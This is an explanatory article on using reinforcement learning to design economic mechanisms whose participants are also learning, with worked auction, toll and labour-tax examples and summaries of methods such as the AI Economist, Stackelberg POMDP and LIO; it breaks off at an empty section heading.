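# Using learning agents to design rules that govern other learning agents

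## What does it mean to learn the rules of a game whose players are also learning?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people with their own goals. A government sets a tax schedule, a seller picks an auction format, or an online platform fixes its fees, and the people affected then do whatever benefits them most. Economists have mostly derived good rules by hand. Since about 2002, computer scientists have also used computers to search for them. In the newest form of this search, the program that proposes the rules and the simulated participants both learn. The participants practise under the proposed rules until they find out what benefits them, and the program then revises the rules based on the result.

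In two-level learning, a learning system called the designer (also the planner, principal or leader in papers) chooses the rules, and the agents or people who act under them are called participants, or followers. The participants learn in an inner loop, and the designer learns in an outer loop around it. The rules are called the mechanism. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field of mechanism design, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007). Bids and tax returns are examples of such messages.

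### One item, two bidders

Suppose a seller offers a bicycle to Anna, who values it at 8, and Ben, who values it at 5. Each submits one sealed bid without knowing the other's value. Each person's value is private information, which economists call a type and write as θᵢ for participant i. The seller wants the bicycle to go to whoever values it most, but sees only the bids.

In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. If Anna bids her true value of 8, she pays 8 and gains nothing. A bid of 6 would still have beaten Ben's bid of 5, which is his true value, and left her with a gain of 2. Both bidders therefore have a reason to bid below their values, and how far below depends on what each guesses the other will bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the textbook case, in which both values are equally likely to fall anywhere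 between zero and some maximum. In that case, each bidder does best by bidding half their value, provided that the other does the same. Anna bids 4, Ben bids 2.5, and the seller collects 4.

In a second-price auction the higher bidder still wins but pays the other person's bid. Anna bids 8, pays 5 and gains 3. A bid of 12 would have brought her the same result, and a bid of 4 would have lost her a bicycle that she could have had for 5. Ben wouldn't gain by exaggerating either, since with a bid of 9 he would win but pay 8 for something worth 5 to him. A bidder's own bid settles only whether she wins, and the other person's bid sets the price, so no bid does better than an honest one. In the textbook case, the seller's expected revenue is the same in either format, a third of the maximum value.

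A participant's best response is the action that pays most, given the rules and what everybody else does:

BRᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = the aᵢ that maximises uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the participant's own action, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, and uᵢ is the participant's payoff. Halving one's value is a best response to a rival who halves. Honest bidding in the second-price auction is a best response to anything at all, and a mechanism with this property for every participant is strategyproof. If r stands for reports and Uᵢ for what participant i gains, reckoned at the true type θᵢ, the condition is:

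Uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) for every other report rᵢ and all reports r₋ᵢ by the others

It might seem that a search for good rules has to include mechanisms under which people lie, since some of those could do better than any honest one. The revelation principle removes the worry. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain it with an "interface layer" between the participants and the original mechanism. In the first-price auction, Anna would tell the interface 8 and the interface would submit 4 for her. It already shades her bid as she would have done herself, so she gains nothing by lying to it, and the winner and the payment stay as they were. In general, if participants play equilibrium strategies s in a mechanism g, there is an honest mechanism f with identical results:

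f(θ) = g(s(θ))

A designer can therefore confine the search to mechanisms in which people report their types and have no reason to lie. This honesty can be weaker than in the second-price auction, because Anna's truthful report to the interface is best only if Ben also reports truthfully. To rely on the principle, the designer must also assume that participants will reach the intended equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that many mechanisms have several equilibria, and that in auctions where both buyers and sellers submit prices, some of them involve very little trade. When the participants are learning programs, which equilibrium they reach, if any, depends on how they learn.

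### The designer moves first

A designer announces the rules and the participants respond. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, trace the study of this order of moves to Heinrich von Stackelberg's work of 1934 on markets with two firms. In a Stackelberg equilibrium the first mover commits to whatever serves it best, given how the others will then respond. With m for the mechanism, BR(m) for the participants' joint response to it, and W for the designer's objective:

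m* = the m that maximises W(m, BR(m))

W is often a social welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the whole group, though a seller may simply want revenue. Written out in full, the designer's problem has one optimisation inside another:

maximise W(m, a*) over the rules m,
subject to: for every participant i, a*ᵢ maximises uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ; m)

A small traffic problem, which Garrido-Merchán also uses, can be solved by hand. Two roads lead to the same town. The wide one takes an hour in any traffic. The narrow one takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everybody takes it and spends an hour. Suppose the designer puts a toll on the narrow road, worth τ hours of a driver's time. Drivers shift to the wide road until travel time plus toll is the same on both, so x + τ = 1 and the solution to the inner problem is x* = 1 − τ. The outer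 problem is to pick the τ that minimises average travel time, (1 − τ)² + τ. The best toll is worth half an hour, and it cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 45.

The calculation works because x* has a formula. In an economy with trading, saving and several kinds of worker, nobody can write one down, so two-level learning replaces both steps with trial and error.

The nested form also leaves open which response the designer should assume when participants have several equally good ones, some of which may be much better for the designer than others. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Russian research tradition, dating from 1969, that scores each set of rules twice, once assuming the response best for the designer and once assuming the worst. The same rules can score very well under the first assumption and poorly under the second.

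The usual tool for the trial and error is reinforcement learning (RL). An RL agent has a policy, written π(a | o), which gives the probability of each action a when the agent observes o. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward in total. For a participant, the reward is its own payoff under the current rules. For the designer, the actions are the rules and the reward is W. RL is attractive because it needs only a simulator to practise in, with no equations for how people respond. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that the algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

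### From derivation to search

The classic results came from proofs. William Vickrey analysed the second-price auction in 1961, Allan Gibbard published the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and Roger Myerson derived the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981. In 1983, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer and a seller each keep their value private and can walk away, no mechanism can bring about every mutually beneficial sale without an outside subsidy. This limit also applies to learned mechanisms.

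Forty years of work with proofs produced only a small number of standard mechanisms, each for one class of problem and one objective, Sandholm writes in *Automated Mechanism Design*. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design* that even the revenue-maximising sale of two items to two bidders remains only partly solved.

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design a new mechanism for each case. The user lists the possible outcomes, the possible types and their probabilities, everyone's payoffs, and the objective. The computer then solves for the probability of each outcome given each combination of reports. To encourage honesty, a true report must give a player at least as high a payoff as any false one. This requirement and the players' willingness to take part can both be written as linear inequalities in the unknown probabilities, so linear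 programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, can find the best solution. If the rules can't use randomness, the problem becomes NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

Sandholm gives an example with a divorcing couple and a painting. Each spouse has a 20 per cent chance of being strongly attached to it. Owning the painting is worth 100 to an attached spouse and 2 to an indifferent one, joint ownership is worth half as much, and burning it is worth −10 to each. When the rules had to be strategyproof, so that honesty was optimal whatever the other spouse did, and payments and lotteries were excluded, the program could do no better than always give the painting to the same spouse. When honesty had to be optimal only if the other spouse was honest too, the program chose a rule under which the spouses share the painting if neither claims attachment, one spouse gets it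 if only that spouse claims attachment, and the arbitrator burns it if both do. The threat of burning deters false claims, since an indifferent spouse expects 0.8 from telling the truth and −0.4 from lying. Expected welfare rises from 21.6 to about 32.5. *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* reports that the same approach also rediscovered Myerson's auction.

Linear programs of this kind need a finite list of types, and they grow exponentially with the number of participants because they must cover every combination of reports. In *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, Vorobeychik and Reeves instead treated design as a two-stage game between designer and participants, with infinitely many types and actions. They found optimal or nearly optimal mechanisms in two areas of application.

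Economists also had agent-based models, which simulate many people or firms following behaviour that a researcher has written by hand. These can represent much richer situations than a proof, but the hand-written behaviour is often rigid, and the researcher usually has to decide in advance what form the rules may take. A few early projects let the simulated traders adapt. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes one by Andrew Byde, in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two highest bids. Varying the weight covers the whole range between the two auctions above. For each of several weights, Byde let bidding strategies evolve and recorded the seller's average revenue. The most profitable weight changed with the number of bidders, their attitude to risk and how closely their information was related. This was already a simple form of two-level learning,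 with only one number for the designer to set.

Neural networks removed the restriction to a few numbers. A network can represent a complete auction, as in RegretNet, which takes bids as input and outputs allocations and payments. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used RL at both levels to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Thoma and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the behaviour learned in such RL simulations is an equilibrium, as the older proofs assumed.

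### Why the participants have to learn

People can change their behaviour when the rules change. Measuring behaviour once and then looking for the rules that work best against it would take much less work, but those rules may not suit how people behave under them. Robert Lucas gave the classic version of this objection in 1976, when economists fitted equations to past data, such as household spending, and used them to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such equations record the decisions people found best under the old policy, and that a new policy changes those decisions. For example, when the government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, households spend a larger share of their remaining income than before because they know the surcharge will end, so a forecast based on the old share is immediately wrong.

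The same mistake is easy to make with the toll road. Data from before the toll show every driver on the narrow road. A forecaster who assumes this habit is fixed will conclude that a toll would raise money but save nobody any time.

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule, instead of treating it as a constant. Two-level learning does this by simulation, since the participants adapt whenever the rules change, and Zheng and colleagues say that their method therefore does not suffer from the Lucas critique. That claim is fair inside the simulator but too strong for a real economy, because the participants' tastes, options and way of learning are still assumptions that somebody wrote into the program. Tacchetti and colleagues point out more generally that results from simulated data are only as valid as the model is plausible. Lucas also thought responses were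 predictable only when people know and understand the new rule, and he had little hope of forecasting their response to unannounced changes. The same difficulty arises when a designer keeps adjusting live rules without explanation.

### How learned rules fail

Poor transfer means rules work well in the setting where the designer learned them but badly in one that is really different. Byde's result shows how easily this can happen, because a payment weight that suits many cautious bidders may be wrong for a few bold ones.

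Overfitting to the simulator is a different fault, in which the designer relies on something that is true only of the program. Suppose simulated bidders never leave an auction, however high the minimum price. A designer seeking revenue will raise that minimum without limit, and real bidders will go elsewhere. This can happen even when the researchers simulate the market they meant to, because the error is in how they modelled it.

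Even when the simulator is accurate, participants can exploit the rules in ways the designer did not foresee, perhaps because the participants in training never searched hard enough to find them. For example, two bidders may discover that they both gain by keeping their bids low. Exploitation can also begin before the rules are adopted. Tacchetti and colleagues describe how people who know that their behaviour will serve as training data can act to influence the rules.

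Poor transfer, overfitting and exploits need different checks. To test transfer, researchers can move the rules to a setting with known differences and measure how much worse they perform. To test for overfitting, they can change simulator details that shouldn't matter. To look for exploits, they can freeze the rules and keep training one participant against them. Any of these faults could cause welfare to fall when the rules are first used with real people, so researchers can't tell from the fall alone which one to fix.

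## How can a designer be trained when every change of rules changes behaviour?

A simple labour tax shows the difficulty. A worker earns a wage w for each unit of labour l and pays a share t of the income in tax. Effort costs the worker l²/2, so the worker picks the l that maximises:

(1 − t)wl − l²/2

The worker's best response is to supply l = (1 − t)w units of labour, where t is the tax rate and w is the pay per unit. The designer wants revenue, which is twl, or t(1 − t)w² once the worker has adapted. With w = 10 and t = 0.6, the worker supplies 4 units of labour, earns 40 and pays 24 in tax.

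If the designer raised the tax and labour stayed at 4, revenue would rise with a slope of wl = 40, or 0.4 per percentage point. But labour falls as the tax rises, with a slope of −10, which lowers the slope of revenue by 0.6 × 10 × 10 = 60. The true slope is 40 − 60 = −20, so the designer should cut the tax. Revenue peaks at 25, when t = 0.5.

Retraining the worker after every tax change does not correct the mistake of treating labour as fixed. When labour has fully adapted to the current rate, the slope of revenue with labour held fixed is (1 − t)w², which is positive at every rate below 100 per cent. A designer that follows this slope keeps raising the tax until the worker stops working and revenue is zero. The designer needs to account for how labour will respond to a change in the tax, which the current level of labour doesn't show.

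The designer can also reverse a good change because it measured the result too early. If it cuts the tax from 60 to 50 per cent, revenue drops from 24 to 20 while the worker still supplies 4 units, and reaches 25 only after the worker has adjusted.

### Training both levels together

The AI Economist trains its tax designer and its simulated workers at the same time. Both update their networks during every training episode, and the designer does not wait for the workers to reach a best response, although Zheng and colleagues describe the training as an inner and an outer loop. The workers gather materials, trade and build houses over ten simulated tax years. At the start of each year the designer sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets.

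The workers can see the current rates, which helps with the slope problem. A worker that has experienced many different rates can change its labour as soon as the designer tries new ones, so the welfare the designer observes already reflects that change.

Early in training the workers have no such experience and act almost at random, in an economy where many actions take effort but few bring income. A designer also acting at random will often set very high rates. In the labour-tax example, a rate of 90 per cent leaves the worker 1 per unit of labour, so the payoff is l − l²/2. The best choice is one unit of labour, which yields 0.5. A beginner who tries 5 units ends up with −7.5, and any amount above 2 is worse than doing nothing. Such a worker may learn to stop working. The training method uses only experience from the worker's current behaviour, so a worker who has stopped gathers little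 evidence that work could be worthwhile, even if taxes later fall.

To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues use a curriculum, which starts with an easy version of the problem and gradually makes it harder. For the first 50 million steps there is no tax, and the penalty for labour rises gradually so that agents can experiment early in training. Training then continues with taxes for another billion steps, and the cap on tax rates also rises gradually. In the 2020 version of the work, the cap rose linearly from 10 per cent to 100 per cent by 54 million samples.

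The curriculum also controls how random the designer's own choices are. Entropy measures this randomness:

H(π) = −E[log π(a | o)]

The entropy H of the designer's choices is zero if it always makes the same choice in a given situation, and highest if all choices are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds H, multiplied by a weight, to the reward the designer is trained to increase. A large weight early on keeps the taxes close to random, so the workers learn how to respond to a wide range of them. Random taxes are useful at this stage because the workers already know how to earn a living and the cap rules out the harshest rates. The weight then falls, and at roughly 30 million steps the designer begins to choose rates for their effect on welfare.

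The late start was necessary. When the weight fell too quickly, the designer failed to improve welfare, partly because half-trained workers behaved poorly, which distorted its reward. The designer can learn very little about which tax is better from workers who have not yet learned to earn.

Training is still somewhat unstable even with all these measures. Welfare falls when the taxes are introduced, swings widely during early training, and then settles above the level reached under the comparison tax schedules. Zheng and colleagues also had to tune the curriculum using both systematic and manual search, so a different simulated economy would probably need its own tuning.

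Joint training also doesn't guarantee a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives two conditions under which the best solution to the designer's training problem is such an equilibrium. Training must find the participants' best response to every set of rules it tries, and it must score the rules against that response. The AI Economist doesn't meet the first condition, because the workers don't train to convergence under each tax schedule. Its taxes may still be good, but they need testing against workers who have had time to adapt.

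### Scoring the whole learning path

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, hold the rules still while the participants learn. Each round of the outer loop begins with new participants who behave at random. They play under the current rules, adjust their behaviour to raise their own payoffs, and play again. The designer's score is the sum of what it earned along the way:

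S(m) = R(m, p₀) + R(m, p₁) + … + R(m, p_K)

Here m stands for the rules, pₖ for the participants' behaviour after k learning steps, and R for the designer's return at each step. The designer adjusts m to raise S, and the next round begins with new participants.

If the whole simulation is differentiable, the designer can calculate the slope of S through all the learning steps. If not, Balaguer and colleagues use evolution strategies, running the inner loop 256 times with slightly different rules and then moving the rules towards the versions that scored well. In the labour-tax example, this is like letting one worker adapt to a rate of 55 per cent and another to 65. Revenue settles at 24.75 under the lower rate and 22.75 under the higher, so the designer learns to cut the tax without needing a formula for labour.

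Balaguer and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, on 12 repeated games in which two players each choose between two actions. The designer was one of the players, and its fixed strategy served as the rules for a learning opponent. After 10,000 outer steps, each containing 50 learning steps, the designer did as well as the best alternative strategy in 11 games. It did clearly better only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

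They then turned to a game in which four participants with unequal endowments each decide what fraction to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and the mechanism divides it among them. If the division is poorly designed, participants do best by contributing little and taking a share of what the others put in. With simulated learners, the trained mechanism produced higher total welfare than equal shares, random shares and two rules that paid in proportion to contributions.

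The researchers also ran this game with people, in 236 groups of four who played for real money. Each group first played under equal shares and then under two further mechanisms, and the trained mechanism again did better. When somebody dropped out, a program made random choices in their place. The researchers removed these choices, 39 per cent of all responses, from the analysis. But the people who stayed had still been playing with the program, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how four people adapt to the mechanism together.

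The designer's score includes what it earns before participants have adapted, and this can change which rules look best. Suppose that the worker in the tax example starts at 8 units of labour and closes half the gap to the best response after each round. If the designer adds up revenue over the first five rounds, the best tax is about 75 per cent, because the worker has not yet cut back fully. Once labour has settled, that rate raises about 19 a round, compared with 25 at a rate of 50 per cent. If the designer adds up revenue over 50 rounds instead, the best rate is about 52 per cent.

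This kind of score makes sense if the designer cares about the transition, as a government might, but it is the wrong target if the aim is the best outcome after people have adapted. According to Gerstgrasser and Parkes, this is why the method is not guaranteed to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium either.

### Making adaptation part of the designer's problem

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) lets the participants learn first and rewards the designer only afterwards. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard way to describe a problem in which a single RL agent sees only part of its environment. The paper turns the designer's problem into a POMDP by treating the participants' learning as part of the designer's environment.

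Each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, a response model simulates how the participants adapt. It starts afresh and repeatedly queries the designer's policy by presenting a possible history of the game and recording what the designer does. The simulated participants use the answers to improve their behaviour, while the designer receives no reward. In the reward phase, the participants' behaviour stays fixed, the game restarts, and the designer earns its usual reward. For the labour tax, the worker would try different amounts of labour in the response phase, and the designer would collect revenue only on the amount the worker settled on.

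Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested how much the timing of the designer's reward matters in a small coordination game. The designer and one participant each choose A or B. If both choose A, the designer gets 2 and the participant 0.001. If both choose B, the designer gets 1 and the participant 2. The participant gets nothing if the choices differ, so if the designer commits to A, the participant will eventually choose A too. But the participant needs time to discover a gain as small as 0.001. When the designer earned reward only after the participant had learned, all 25 training runs reached the payoff of 2. When the reward also counted during learning, only 5 of 25 did. In a version where each mismatch cost the designer 5, all 25 runs still reached that payoff when the reward came only after learning, and none did when it also counted during learning.

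The designer must also follow the same policy in both phases. Otherwise, it could announce a tax of zero in the response phase, wait for the worker to settle on 10 units of labour, and then charge 90 per cent. Revenue would be 90, above the true maximum of 25, but only because the worker had adapted to a tax of zero. The paper therefore restricts the designer to memoryless policies. The designer can still use everything it has observed within the current game, but it can't remember earlier queries or tell which phase it is in.

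Gerstgrasser and colleagues confirmed the danger in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave some designers a signal that showed which phase they were in. These designers gave answers in the response phase that led the participant to cooperate, then betrayed it in the reward phase. They earned 0 per round, the highest payoff in the game, while designers without the signal earned −0.8.

### What the theorem guarantees

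Let π be the designer's policy and B(π) the response model's output, which may be random. The designer wants to maximise its expected reward J against participants who behave according to a draw f from B(π):

J(π) = E[R(π, f)], with f drawn from B(π)

Theorem 5.1 in the paper establishes that every policy the designer could commit to has a matching memoryless policy in the two-phase problem with the same expected reward, and vice versa. This holds because the response phase runs the same learning procedure on answers from the same policy as under commitment, so it produces the same distribution of participant behaviour. The reward phase then starts a new game against that behaviour, and only reward earned in this phase counts. The best memoryless policy is therefore also the best policy to commit to.

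The guarantee depends on finding that best policy, and the theorem does not show that RL will find it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the training only by experiment. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses when training converges for a different nested method, and it allows for participants with several equally good policies.

The theorem also takes the response model as given. The model need not produce an equilibrium, and real participants may learn differently. The designer can therefore overfit to the simulated participants, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn.

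### Learning from actions that earned nothing

The response phase brings no reward, but training the designer only on the reward phase repeats the mistake from the labour tax. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give an example with a single query. The designer chooses 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The participant observes one such choice, X, and copies it. The designer then makes a fresh choice, A, and earns 2X − A. Its average reward is 2p − p = p, so it should make p as large as possible.

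A designer trained only on its second choice learns to lower p, because choosing 1 loses it 1. The gain of 2 comes through the first choice, which taught the participant what to do. In the paper's calculation, the expected slopes are −1 from the second choice and +2 from the first, which add up to the correct slope of +1. In 25 runs that began at p = 0.5, training on both choices raised the average p to 0.989, and training on the second alone lowered it to 0.011.

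Gerstgrasser and Parkes had earlier proved that RL can fail to converge if participants switch to their best response at once, with no adaptation that the designer can experience. The designer then has no record of how its actions produced their behaviour.

Training on both phases makes the reward hard to predict. The designer may observe the same thing at the start of the participants' learning and near the end, even though its action has different consequences. To help, Gerstgrasser and colleagues train the designer's actor, the network that chooses its actions, alongside a centralised critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic receives information from inside the simulator, such as the phase and how far the participants' learning has progressed. The actor receives only what the designer would observe in the real game, and only the actor is used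 after training.

### Two buyers and two messages

The paper's first application is a sale of one item to two buyers. Buyer 1 values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8, and at 1 otherwise. Buyer 2 values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. The designer wants to maximise welfare, which is the item's value to the buyer who gets it. If the designer knew both values, it could always give the item to the buyer who values it most, and expected welfare would be 0.440.

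A price-only mechanism makes each buyer a single offer, one buyer at a time. Buyers have no reason to behave strategically, since refusing a good price will not bring a better one. The best such mechanism offers the item to Buyer 2 at 0.2 and, if Buyer 2 refuses, gives it to Buyer 1 for free. The item goes to the buyer who values it less only when Buyer 1 values it at 1 and Buyer 2 values it at 0.4. This happens with probability 0.1 and loses 0.6 in welfare, so expected welfare is 0.440 − 0.060 = 0.380.

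A message mechanism first lets each buyer send one of two labels, L or H. Neither label has a built-in meaning. Suppose buyers with their lower value send L and buyers with their higher value send H. The mechanism can then choose its first offer as follows, and offer the item to the other buyer for nothing after a refusal:

| Buyer 1 sends | Buyer 2 sends | First offer |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | Buyer 1, at 0 |
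| H | L | Buyer 1, at 0 |
| L | H | Buyer 2, at 0.2 |
| H | H | Buyer 1, at 0.4 |

The item now always goes to the buyer who values it most, expected welfare is 0.440, and neither buyer would gain by switching labels. If Buyer 1 values the item at 1, sending H brings an expected gain of 0.80 and sending L only 0.50, because a Buyer 1 who sends L loses the item whenever Buyer 2 sends H. If Buyer 1 values the item at 0.2, both labels bring 0.10. If Buyer 2 values it at 0.4, H brings 0.16 and L brings nothing. If Buyer 2 values it at 0, neither label brings anything.

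During training, the buyers had to learn which label to send. They used a method called multiplicative weights, which kept a separate pair of weights on the two labels for each possible buyer value and multiplied a label's weight by 1.1 to the power u when its payoff was u. With suitable settings, this method is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The response phase continued until no buyer could expect to gain more than 0.05 by switching to one fixed label. That limit is loose, since the total advantage of messages in this example is 0.06, but the exact solution above shows that the advantage doesn't depend on this limit.

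All 25 training runs reached 0.440. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then made the problem harder by giving each buyer three to six equally likely values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, while keeping two buyers and two labels. The number of possible values is the number of buyer types. They evaluated the mechanism every 200 episodes during training, and the table shows each run's best and final checkpoints.

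| Types per buyer | Highest possible welfare | Best price-only mechanism | Learned mechanism, average of best checkpoints | Runs reaching highest welfare at best checkpoint | Runs reaching it at final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 100% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.690 | 20% | 0% |
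| 6 | 0.694 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |

At its best checkpoint, every run beat the best price-only mechanism. Even with six types, the learned mechanisms captured about three quarters of the possible improvement on average. But full efficiency became rare as the number of types grew, and with five types the runs that had found it lost it by the end of training. For six types, the results don't show whether two labels are too few or the search missed a good solution. The markets are also so small that a computer can calculate welfare exactly by going through every combination of values and messages.

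### Making the response phase cheaper

The main drawback of the two-phase method is that participants have to learn again for every version of the rules. If the designer's policy contains no randomness within an episode, the program can reduce the computation by storing the policy's answers and reusing them when the same situations come up again. In the two-buyer sale, this limits the response phase to eight distinct queries, however long the buyers take to learn.

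Gerstgrasser and Parkes introduced a more general solution, which trains a participant in advance to respond to many different designers. This meta-learned participant queries the designer's policy with a short, fixed list of inputs and adapts to the outputs without further training. In their experiments, this approach needed far fewer samples than earlier methods. Thoma and colleagues also do the heavy computation in advance, using networks pretrained to approximate a game's equilibrium, but their method applies only to games in which participants each choose once, at the same time.

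The 2026 paper tests meta-learned participants on a much harder task, based on the Atari game *Space Invaders*. A seller and a buyer each play their own copy of the game, shooting at aliens, and both start without ammunition. Five times during play, the seller receives one bullet and names a price between 0 and 1. The buyer names the most it will pay, and the bullet is sold if the seller's price is no higher than that. Points from shooting count only a tenth as much for the seller as for the buyer, so there is usually something to gain from a sale. Both have to learn how to play from screen images and what a bullet is worth from experience.

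Either side can be the designer, which commits to its prices or limits first. The other side is the meta-learned participant, which asks five questions, one for each trade. In a check before the main training, the meta-learned buyer bought all five bullets at constant prices up to 0.5, fewer at higher prices, and none at a price of 1.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the training 25 times with the seller as the designer, who commits first, and 25 times with the buyer in that role. When the seller committed first, the average price was 0.656, and the seller earned 3.28 and the buyer 1.02. When the buyer committed first, the average price was 0.235, and the seller earned 1.17 and the buyer 2.43. The 50 final training runs took about six hours of computing time each. Runs this short would not have been possible if the participant had needed to relearn the game for every change in price.

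The speed depends on how much a few answers can reveal about the designer's policy. Five prices completely describe the commercial side of this game, but a tax code or a large marketplace may not reduce to a short list. All 25 runs for each role used the same trained participant, so their close agreement does not show what would happen with a different participant. The method also handles only one participant so far. With several, each participant's response depends on the others' responses, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

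## Can the designer calculate how an incentive will change what others learn?

Most of the methods above treat participants' learning as a black box. A designer that knows how participants learn can instead calculate how a change in the rules will affect what they learn. Each learning step is a formula in which new behaviour equals old behaviour plus an adjustment that depends on the rules, so the designer can differentiate it with respect to the rules.

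In the labour tax, suppose the worker moves only a fraction β of the way towards the best response, (1 − t)w:

l′ = l + β[(1 − t)w − l]

The bracket is the slope of the worker's payoff, so this is also one step of gradient ascent with step size β. Raising the tax rate t lowers next-step labour at a rate of βw. Revenue after the step is twl′, and its slope is:

wl′ − βtw²

For a worker who earns w = 10 per unit and has settled at 4 units under a 60 per cent tax, the slope is 40 − 60β. With β = 1 the slope is −20, and the designer correctly cuts the tax. With β = 0.1 the slope is +34, and the designer raises the tax instead.

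### Agents that pay each other

A meta-gradient is a slope calculated through another agent's learning step. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses meta-gradients to train agents that reward one another. In its method, LIO, each agent has a policy for its own actions and a separate incentive function that sets how much it rewards others for theirs. Each agent is therefore both a designer and a participant, and pursues its own payoff.

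Let η stand for the giver's incentive parameters and θ for the recipient's policy parameters. The recipient takes action a after observing o, collects a total reward G that includes the incentive, and updates its policy:

θ̂ = θ + β G(η) ∇ log π(a | o)

The agents then play again with their updated policies, and the giver records its own reward J. By the chain rule, the effect of the incentive on that reward is:

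dJ/dη = (dθ̂/dη) × (dJ/dθ̂), where dθ̂/dη = β ∇ log π(a | o) × dG/dη

For example, suppose a recipient with learning rate β pulls a lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Each pull costs the recipient 1 and is worth 10 to the giver, who pays the recipient η per pull. The recipient's expected payoff is p(η − 1), so a small increase in η raises the next θ by βp(1 − p) times that increase. At p = 0.5 and η = 1, this factor is β/4. The giver's expected reward before payments rises at a rate of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 per unit of θ, so the meta-gradient is 2.5 × β/4 = 0.625β. Raising η also costs the giver 0.5 per unit, because the recipient pulls half the time. With β = 1, the giver gains by raising the incentive, but with β = 0.1, the cost exceeds the benefit visible after one step.

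The cost can drive incentives to zero before their effect on learning is measurable, which Yang and colleagues list as an open problem. The factor p(1 − p) is also close to zero if the recipient almost never pulls the lever, so the researchers set a minimum exploration rate for all agents and lowered it over time.

"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent can leave through a door and earn 10, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1, so the best possible total is 9. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to this total, and groups of three, in which two must pull, came close to their maximum of 8. Agents that couldn't give rewards ended with negative totals. Ordinary RL agents with an extra "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. Standard RL evaluates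 an action by what follows in the same episode, whereas giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

An agent uses a meta-gradient to pursue its own objective. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate, and their joint reward was near −2. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected against it, and the joint reward was lower, at about −3.

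The basic method needs the recipients' policy parameters and gradients. In another version, each agent fits a model of the others' policies to their observed actions and differentiates through a simulated update. This version also solved both Escape Room games, though more slowly. It still needs the others' observations and rewards.

### One step ahead may be too few

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a single central designer set incentives to maximise social welfare. They tested their method, MetaGrad, on an Escape Room with five agents, two of whom must pull the lever. At best, three agents earn 10 each, and subtracting 2 for the two pulls and slightly more than 2 for the incentives leaves about 26. MetaGrad reached this total, as well as the best possible total of about 40 with ten agents and five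 pullers. With a designer trained by standard RL, only one of eight runs succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the earlier search for good settings.

MetaGrad looked ahead by one learning step in all these experiments. The labour tax shows how this can mislead. If the designer keeps following the one-step slope while the worker keeps adapting, the process settles where the slope is zero and labour equals (1 − t)w. This gives:

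(1 − t)w² − βtw² = 0, so t = 1/(1 + β)

With β = 1, the tax settles at the correct 50 per cent and raises 25. With β = 0.1, it settles at about 91 per cent and raises only 8.3. The worker eventually responds fully, but the designer counts only a tenth of that response each time it calculates the slope.

Looking further ahead helps, but every extra step adds computation. If the designer differentiates through M steps under a constant tax and counts the revenue at the end, 1 − (1 − β)^M replaces β in the formula. With β = 0.1 and ten steps, the tax settles at about 61 per cent and raises 23.9.

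Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied MetaGrad to the simulated economy from the AI Economist. In the one run they examined in detail, welfare, measured as productivity times equality, peaked around episode 1,300, when heavy taxes on skilled agents had made incomes nearly equal. Productivity then collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900, and recovered after the designer changed the taxes. They attribute the early peak to the delay before taxes affect productivity. This fits the one-step explanation, but they did not test that explanation by varying the number of steps.

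### Calculating the final response

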